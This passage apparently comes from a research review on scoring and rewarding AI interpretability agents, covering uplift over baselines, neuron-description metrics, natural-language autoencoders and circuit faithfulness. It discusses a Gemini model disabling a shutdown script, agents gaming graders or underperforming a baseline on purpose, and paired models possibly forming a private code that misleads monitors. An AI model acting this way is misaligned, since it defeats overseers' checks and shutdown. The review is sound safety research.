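DeepMind's team had changed course a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on current models. For example, if the goal is to detect hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task could be to find an aim planted in a current model. A proxy task is worth using only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

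The proposal grew partly out of the team's disappointment with SAEs. In 2024 they measured progress mainly by reconstruction and sparsity, which they now consider a serious tactical mistake. They could see the scores improving but didn't know how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what lowering it would let anyone do. They learned much more from the practical tests.

Their other main recommendation is to try the simplest method first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This test supported their explanation,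 so they did not study the model's activations. Follow-up work by another group found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover other models.

Nanda and colleagues warn that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, and changing the task when this happens. A human team can do this at any point in a project, but a reinforcement-learning run keeps optimising the task it was given until someone intervenes.

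*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that comparison with black-box baselines selects for work that beats the baselines, which may not be the work that produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection by allowing tasks that test understanding directly. For example, a researcher might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people, or the effect of a change to its activations. But many practical tasks don't test understanding directly. A method may detect harmful requests better without providing any new explanation.

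### Uplift over a baseline as a reward

If developers reward an agent only for success at the task, it will learn to use whatever works, which in the comparisons above would usually be a linear probe, a good prompt or a careful reading of the outputs. The pragmatic vision recommends this behaviour, and it makes sense when developers only need the task done. But rewarding only task success is a poor way to train an agent to explain networks, because the agent would have less and less reason to examine them as training went on.

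Rewarding an agent only for success can also corrupt the evidence. In the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, more misbehaviour after steering suggested that the tests had understated how often the model misbehaves. An agent rewarded for raising that rate could search for steering directions that cause misbehaviour, whether or not they reduce evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues therefore say that researchers should optimise only for suppressing evaluation awareness and leave the rate of misbehaviour as an independent result.

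Developers could instead require the agent to use white-box tools, but the agent might work out the answer from the model's outputs, then run an SAE and cite a few latents whose labels happen to fit. A grader could check for this by secretly giving the agent SAE results from an unrelated model. If the agent does just as well with those, the tool contributed nothing to its answer.

A more promising idea is to reward uplift, the amount by which the white-box method beats the best simple method:

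$$U = S_{\text{white-box}} - \max_b S_b,$$

where *S* is the score on the task and *b* ranges over the baselines. Everything then depends on which baselines the grader includes. Suppose an agent can work on either of two projects, and the grader has a weak and a strong baseline for each. For harmful requests, these are a keyword filter and a linear probe. For unexpected behaviours, they are one direct question to the model and a large, varied set of prompts. The scores here are invented:

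| Project | White-box score | Weak baseline | Uplift over weak | Strong baseline | Uplift over strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | 92% | 70% | +22 points | 96% | −4 points |
| Finding unexpected behaviours | 45% | 35% | +10 points | 38% | +7 points |

With the weak baselines, the agent gets more than twice as much reward for the first project as for the second, even though a linear probe would do the first project's task better than the agent's method. With the strong baselines, only the second project gets any reward. The agent's research is the same in both cases. Kantamneni and colleagues found that researchers can easily mistake a weak baseline for a strong one even when they are trying to be fair.

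Rewarding uplift over a baseline instead of the raw score makes less difference when the tasks are fixed. Subtracting the same baseline from every attempt at a task doesn't change which attempt is best, and many reinforcement-learning methods already subtract an average score. The baseline matters when the agent chooses its own projects, or when developers decide whether to keep a method. Even then, an agent that can choose its methods could earn uplift by finding a better prompt than the one the grader uses as the baseline.

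To measure how much access to a model's internals helps, the grader could run the same agent with and without white-box tools and reward the difference. But the agent can then raise its reward by doing badly without the tools. The grader therefore needs a separate baseline agent that is rewarded only for solving the task. This agent should have the same computing budget and as much time to improve its prompts.

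The difference between two scores is also noisier than either score. In the second project, with 100 independent test cases for each method, the 7-point uplift would have a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take nearly 5,000 cases per method, or somewhat fewer if both methods were tested on the same cases and tended to fail on the same ones. Tasks such as auditing a whole model rarely have that many cases available.

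Finally, the baseline has to be measured again for each new target model. If Lindsey is right about written reasoning, black-box scores will fall on newer models, and an agent compared with an old baseline could get too little credit. Better language models could also improve the black-box methods, as they might for the simple diffing method, and an old baseline would then give the agent too much credit. The comparison should also include cost. Google's attack probes would show almost no gain in accuracy over a language model, but they are useful because of their low cost.

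## Do automatic scores for written explanations reward true explanations?

A reward for uplift needs a practical task, and an agent can do well on many practical tasks without explaining anything. Developers who want explanations can score the written explanation instead. In the usual automatic method, a language model uses the written description of a neuron or an SAE latent to predict when that unit fires. The score measures how well the predictions match the recorded activations.

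### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, saw how strongly the neuron fired on each token, and wrote a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then read the description and a passage without the activations, and predicted the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

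$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}}.$$

Few neurons had a good description by this measure. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

Correlation gives most weight to the strongest activations. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on "car" and weakly on "cat", and its activations on "A cat saw my car" are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 8. The simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 from the description "cars". The correlation is 0.97, although the description leaves out cats.

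Paulo and colleagues later proposed two tests that need less compute, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a judge model reads the description and a mixture of passages, then predicts which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the judge predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the unit. A description that identifies the right topic but the wrong token can pass detection and fail fuzzing.

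For example, suppose the judge in a detection test sees 12 passages that activate a latent and 12 that don't. It picks ten, and nine of those do activate the latent. Precision, the share of its picks that are right, is 9/10 = 0.90. Recall, the share of the activating passages that it found, is 9/12 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.75}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 0.82.$$

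### How a poor description can score well

An F1 of 0.82 is only 0.15 higher than the empty description "any text" would score on the same test. Given that description, the judge would pick all 24 passages, for a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

The choice of negatives matters even more. For example, suppose a latent fires only on informal French and is described as "French text". If the 12 negatives are random English passages, the judge makes no mistakes and the description scores 1. If they are formal French, the judge picks everything and the score drops to 0.67, the same as for the empty description. Vagueness therefore lowers the score only slightly when the negatives are random text, because a vague description still excludes most of them.

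Drawing the positives only from the strongest activations hides the opposite fault. If a latent fires on all French text but most strongly on recipes, the label "French recipes" will score perfectly, because every positive in the test is a recipe. The label "words starting with S" would pass for the same reason when applied to the absorbed latent described earlier.

Balanced tests also make descriptions look more useful than they are on ordinary text, where most units rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and a judge using its description correctly classifies 95% of both activating and non-activating passages. Among 10,000 random passages, the judge will pick nine or ten of the ten that activate the neuron and about 500 that don't, so only about 2% of its picks will be right.

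None of these tests measures the unit's effect on the output, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between explanation scores and steering. Heap and colleagues also showed, using random networks, that a description can be true without being about anything the network has learned.

A grader can fix some of this by sampling positive examples across the whole range of activations, choosing negative examples that nearly fit the description, and reporting results at the natural firing rate. Testing effects also requires an intervention.

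### Explainers and agents that work towards the score

Developers can use a score to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled descriptions for each neuron, then fine-tune a model to write more like them. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research laboratory Transluce, released an explainer fine-tuned in roughly this way, along with descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The explainer has only 8 billion parameters and takes little compute to run, and its descriptions match a human expert's on automated metrics. That comparison would not reveal a description that exploits the metrics, because it uses the same kind of metric for both the model and the human.

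An agent can also improve a description by experiment. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) starts with a one-shot description and then tries to falsify it. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, and records the results. It scores the hypothesis on seven metrics, including detection and fuzzing, and uses the weakest scores to revise it.

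One latent in a Gemma 2 model had the one-shot description "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the latent responded to informal French, which this description had missed. In another case, several unrelated hypotheses did about equally well, and the agent reported that the latent probably had more than one meaning.

The overall results are harder to interpret. A refined description ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the last figure covers only 60 latents. But each one-shot description was ranked against up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good and the ranking was random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time, or closer to 50% if the refined versions were nearly identical to one another. Extra attempts alone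 could therefore produce roughly these results. The agent also revised its descriptions using the same metrics that determined the ranking. A fairer test would compare only the agent's final description with the one-shot version, using scores on new passages.

Letting the agent write its own test prompts can also hide descriptions that are too narrow. Its matched controls are a harder test than the random negatives used in ordinary detection. But an agent with the hypothesis "French recipes" will write French recipes as positives and perhaps English recipes as controls, and a latent that fires on all French text will pass this test perfectly. To discover that the description is too narrow, the agent would have to look at real text that activates the latent but that its hypothesis doesn't predict. The system has an optional steering test of causal effect, but the ranking doesn't use it by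 default.

### Training a model to describe activations

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) are the clearest case of heavy optimisation, because reinforcement learning trains the describer directly on an automatic score. One of an NLA's two language models, the verbalizer, writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild *h* from *z* alone. The verbalizer's reward is the negative reconstruction error:

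$$r(h,z) = -\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The formula doesn't compare the description with the text the target model was reading or with anything the model does next.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first initialised the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the target model. Training was unstable, and in some runs the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. They therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text leading up to a token. The team then trained the verbalizer to produce that summary from the token's activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

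Next, in reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the same descriptions. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it made after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the reward and staying close to the initial writing style. After training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

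The descriptions also became more informative, at least on tests where the team knew what the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The team also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

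### Invented detail

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records included a false claim that the text named a particular source. False claims were frequent throughout training, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true.

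Descriptions with these inventions can still score well because a false detail can help the reconstructor. For example, naming the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text involves Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one.

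Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to remove false claims by adding a second reward. A judge model checked each description, and the verbalizer received a higher reward for true claims and a lower one for false claims. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. One passage announced an event of a Korean language programme with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary natural language autoencoder (NLA) placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be false but much less informative.

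Using the judge only for the last 50 training steps worked better. Accuracy rose substantially, and descriptions became only slightly vaguer, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model's activations. The improvement may depend on stopping early, so it doesn't show that the combined reward would be safe under longer optimisation.

### When the reward rises and the descriptions get worse

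Bazzani and Mossing also measured the Goodhart effect directly. They trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps each and tested them during training. Every score improved a lot in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing how the model was solving a maths problem and when a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Other abilities, such as finding a secret word that a model had learned to hide, improved for most of the training.

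They suggest that the NLA drops information useful to an auditor when something else, such as text copied from the input, helps reconstruction more. When they gave an NLA activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, its longest verbatim quotations from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, against about 80% for this NLA. Quoting the text could therefore earn most of the reward, though this NLA did no worse than the others on most tests.

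Still, the descriptions are more than copies of the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the text itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the copying objection with three versions of one model that each hide a different secret word. The prompt was the same for all three, but the descriptions gave three different answers, which a verbalizer that only rewrote the prompt couldn't have produced.

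### The risk of a private code

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could learn meanings that no outsider shares. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "honest" for activations that an ordinary reader would call "deceptive", and vice versa. A reconstructor that has learned the swap rebuilds the activations just as well, so both parts still earn full reward, but an auditor reading the descriptions would be wrong every time. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that consistently relabelling every description doesn't change any reconstruction score if the reconstructor undoes the relabelling. A high score therefore can't show that the descriptions mean what a reader would take them to mean.

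In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers started an NLA from implausible descriptions rather than sensible summaries. Its reconstruction was nearly as good as a standard NLA's, but a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. The readable English in standard NLAs seems to come largely from the warm start and the KL penalty, and little from the reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code hidden in exact wording or word order. But these tests wouldn't detect a code that swaps the meanings of words, since a French translation of "honest" would carry the swapped meaning just as well.

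Denamganaï instead gave the descriptions to a reconstructor from another NLA family that had not been trained with the verbalizer. For an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor did no worse than the original. For one on Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that the verbalizer and its original reconstructor had developed some conventions specific to that pair.

### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

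A larger problem in Denamganaï's experiments was that the descriptions lacked the detail needed to reject a plausible falsehood. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and then altered one or two claims to make false rivals. A monitor had to rank the accounts. Denamganaï scored it by its gain over a floor, which is what the monitor achieves with evidence from the wrong conversation:

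$$\text{gain} = \frac{S - S_{\text{floor}}}{1 - S_{\text{floor}}}.$$

If the floor is 0.50, for instance, a ranking score of 0.56 is a gain of 12%.

On Qwen, monitors that read the descriptions or applied the reconstructor to the activation gained 58–74% when they only had to identify which conversation an account described. When the false accounts were close variants of the true one, a language model reading the descriptions gained 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma. Monitors that read the conversation itself gained 92–100%. Both tests use the same descriptions, so an agent rewarded on the easier test would look successful even though an auditor could not use its descriptions to check details.

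An auditor can usually read the conversation, so a description is most useful for facts that the conversation doesn't settle. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and checked by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found little improvement on a similar question after the first 100 steps. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and cite work in which adding NLAs or similar tools to the transcript didn't improve predictions of whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The probe result suggests that, at least in Denamganaï's two models, some of that information was present and the training objective didn't reward the verbalizer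 for reporting it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" To train one, researchers insert an activation into the prompt of a copy of the target model, ask a question whose answer they know, and fine-tune the copy to give that answer. This training doesn't use a reconstruction score. Denamganaï describes three kinds of training question: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the tokens just before or after the activation.

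A private code gets no reward here, because the oracle's words have to match an English answer that someone outside the system chose. But researchers can only write labels for things they already know, usually from the text. If an activation comes from a conversation in which the user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, the label will mention paradoxes whether or not the model was using that information at that token. The oracle can learn to infer the surrounding text and guess the answer from that. Reliable labels are rare for the questions that matter most in an audit, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, so the oracle has to generalise from easier ones.

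Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. In one test, the expected explanation concerned the model's ethical reasons for avoiding a question about electronic locks, but an oracle said the answer "C4YOURSELF" was meant to be memorable. The team finds these inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the question itself suggests a plausible answer. On Denamganaï's hard test, an oracle's text gave the monitor a gain of 19%, also far below the gain from the conversation.

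### Are neurons already legible?

All these methods assume that the hard part is translating activations into language. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misjudged how hard the original neurons are to read. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project that found good explanations for only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A neuron in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as a pole.)

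Cammarata thinks many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view, superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples, and researchers can study neurons without first training an SAE.

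*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tests the claim with descriptions that research agents wrote for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The negative examples were random text, so they were easy to identify, and the earlier calculation about rare firing applies. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that activates the neurons, but they may miss other things that also do.

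Their third test comes closer to measuring effects. The researchers switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This score is better than plain correlation because it gives more weight to activations the model depends on. But it still tests only when and how strongly the neuron fires. The network's own weights turn the simulated activation into an effect, so a description could misstate that effect without lowering its score.

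Earlier work supports part of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. If Linsefors is right, we could read the neurons and still not know how to read the activations that SAEs and NLAs describe.

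Other researchers were less impressed. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Some of the disagreement is about scale. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model's specialised "expert" blocks raised prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 38% in the smallest to 22% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed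 for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 had no good explanation, that would leave more than 8,000 unexplained neurons contributing to a single token.

The texts in the test matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for results on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. They also propose that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone does.

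The 1.7% and 90% figures also measure different things. The first counts neurons whose description captured over half of the variance, while the second counts poles that an auditor judged to have one main job, in a different model and with better tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the second figure depends on how far the audit goes into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and warns against optimising such a score directly. An agent rewarded for the share of neurons with one job could raise it by broadening its definition of a job, first to include both "do it yourself" and "iy", and then to include mixtures that really are arbitrary.

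## Can agents be scored on circuits and findings that are already known?

A grader who already knows how part of a network works can compare an agent's explanation with the right answer. These answers come from published studies or from networks that researchers build around a mechanism they chose. The grader can also score a circuit without a known answer by removing parts of the model and measuring how its output changes.

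### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual circuit scores come from a study of how GPT-2 Small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Let *F*(*M*) be the average difference for the whole model and *F*(*C*) the average when only the circuit *C* is working. The circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. The whole model averaged 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

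The team used mean ablation on the heads outside the circuit, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

Faithfulness alone is easy to maximise, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Minimality guards against this. For every part *v* of the circuit, there must be some set *K* of other parts such that removing *v* as well makes a clear difference:

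$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{is large}.$$

Completeness guards against leaving things out. If we remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model, the two should still perform alike:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{is small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone, and an explanation includes only one of them. The explanation is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because if we remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty while the model still does the task. GPT-2 Small has similar redundancy. Disabling all its Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the end, reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over.

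Redundancy would also undermine another obvious reward, which is the damage that removing a part does to one task minus the damage it does to general prediction. The subtraction stops an agent from getting reward by breaking the whole model. But an agent that removed the Name Movers would receive very little reward, even though these heads normally supply the answer.

Completeness deals with redundancy in principle, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to test. Tests of random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no problem. When Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases, they found subsets with a completeness gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a reward for faithfulness and small size would have favoured the less complete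 circuit.

### A circuit search trained by reinforcement learning

*MechRL* optimises those two quantities directly, with the reward given earlier. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections between its components, which a quick estimate of importance narrows to 3,000. At each step, the agent cuts up to 30 of these connections, or all those leaving one component, until it chooses to stop. The agent trained on twelve behaviours, made up of four variants of each of three tasks: completing names, choosing a later year, and filling in Python documentation.

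The trained agent then worked on seven new behaviours, including acronyms and subject–verb agreement. After brief extra training on each, its circuits scored between 0.89 and 0.995 for faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match. Even before the extra training, removing the agent's circuits from the model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size didn't reproduce it, so the agent had learned something general about pruning.

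ACDC, an older method that tests connections one at a time, found a smaller circuit than the agent did for nine of ten behaviours. For name completion, ACDC's circuit had 211 connections and the agent's had 1,123, though the agent's was somewhat more faithful.

*MechRL* also reports that the circuits for new behaviours contain most of the components that human researchers had named, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections among 158 components, and a random set of 480 connections would touch nearly every attention head in the model.

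A faithful circuit is also not an explanation, because a reader couldn't learn from a list of 1,123 connections that some heads detect a repeated name and others copy the remaining name.

### One circuit, many scores

The faithfulness score also depends on how the grader removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the name-completion circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated whole heads or single connections, substituted average activations or activations from another sentence, and did so at every token or only at the tokens outside the circuit. Some variants gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. The variant closest to the original hypothesis had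 a median score well over 100%.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.25, or 78%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 300%, which average to 175%. In the real data, a few single prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still fail on many prompts.

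An agent that chooses its own ablation method can pick one that makes its circuit score well. The grader can prevent this by fixing the method in advance, but the method also determines what the circuit has to explain. Mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Setting activations to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever produces it.

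Another difficulty is that different circuits can be equally good. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a series of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the series again, and must continue it. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare words were larger and used different connections, so a researcher might easily mistake them for a separate mechanism. But circuits found with one group of words generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by the circuits for most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

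The method could detect real differences. On a small artificial task where the team had confirmed that two rules relied on different components, it showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Overlap with a published circuit is therefore a poor reward, because an agent could score lower for finding a different circuit that works just as well.

Makou and colleagues also found that a common scoring method can overstate a circuit's accuracy. Many studies score a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in it, including connections the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

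Researchers can count the alternative explanations in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Networks that had learned several tasks at once had fewer. Nobody can make such a count for a language model, so the size of the problem is unknown. But an agent rewarded for passing these tests has no reason to keep looking after it finds one explanation that passes.

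### Comparing agents with published explanations

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. Haklay and colleagues tested whether their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could reproduce the explanations from six published analyses. Two covered name completion, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The others covered choosing a later year, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects, and keeping track of which box contains what. The smallest circuit had 8 attention heads and the largest had 64.

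GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one in the original paper, without seeing which was correct. Claude also grouped the parts by function, and the researchers compared these groups with those in the paper.

The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. The one-pass baseline described earlier did about as well, so a developer who used this score as a reward would have little reason to have the agent run experiments.

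The experts may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent scored against the experts' label could lose reward for describing this head accurately.

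A more serious problem is that Claude had already memorised one of the answers. When asked about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude's recall would have been hard to notice from its reports, because they didn't mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still contained mistakes in their explanations. For the task with boxes, the researchers found no such recall, but Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

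To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team corrupted the evidence. They replaced each experimental result with the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

and raised *α* from 0 to 1. If Claude were only reciting the paper, the noise would make little difference. Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise, but it fell substantially for both systems once *α* passed 0.7. The experimental results therefore mattered. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have seen through moderate noise or filled the gaps from memory. It could also have used the results only to decide which of the roles it remembered fitted each head.

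### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

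$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities.

They then use these distances to score a grouping of the heads. If a head's average distance is *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). The score approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative if the head is closer to another group than to its own. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the silhouette score and agreement with the experts' groups, across the groupings the systems produced.

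| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Names (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, which is good evidence that the test measures something real. But for the same task, the correlation was 0.74 in one model and 0.03 in another. The agent's best grouping also scored higher than the experts' on three tasks, either because it was better or because the agent got lucky in one of several attempts.

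The swap test has a more basic gap as a reward, because it never uses the written descriptions. An agent could measure the swap distances itself, choose the groups with a standard clustering program, and describe them however it liked.

### Finding a latent that experts have already found

SAEScientist-Bench compares agents with experts at finding latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Tan and colleagues give an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text, and ask for the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes test texts, sees which latents fire and submits one latent. The reference is a latent that experts chose using Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents.

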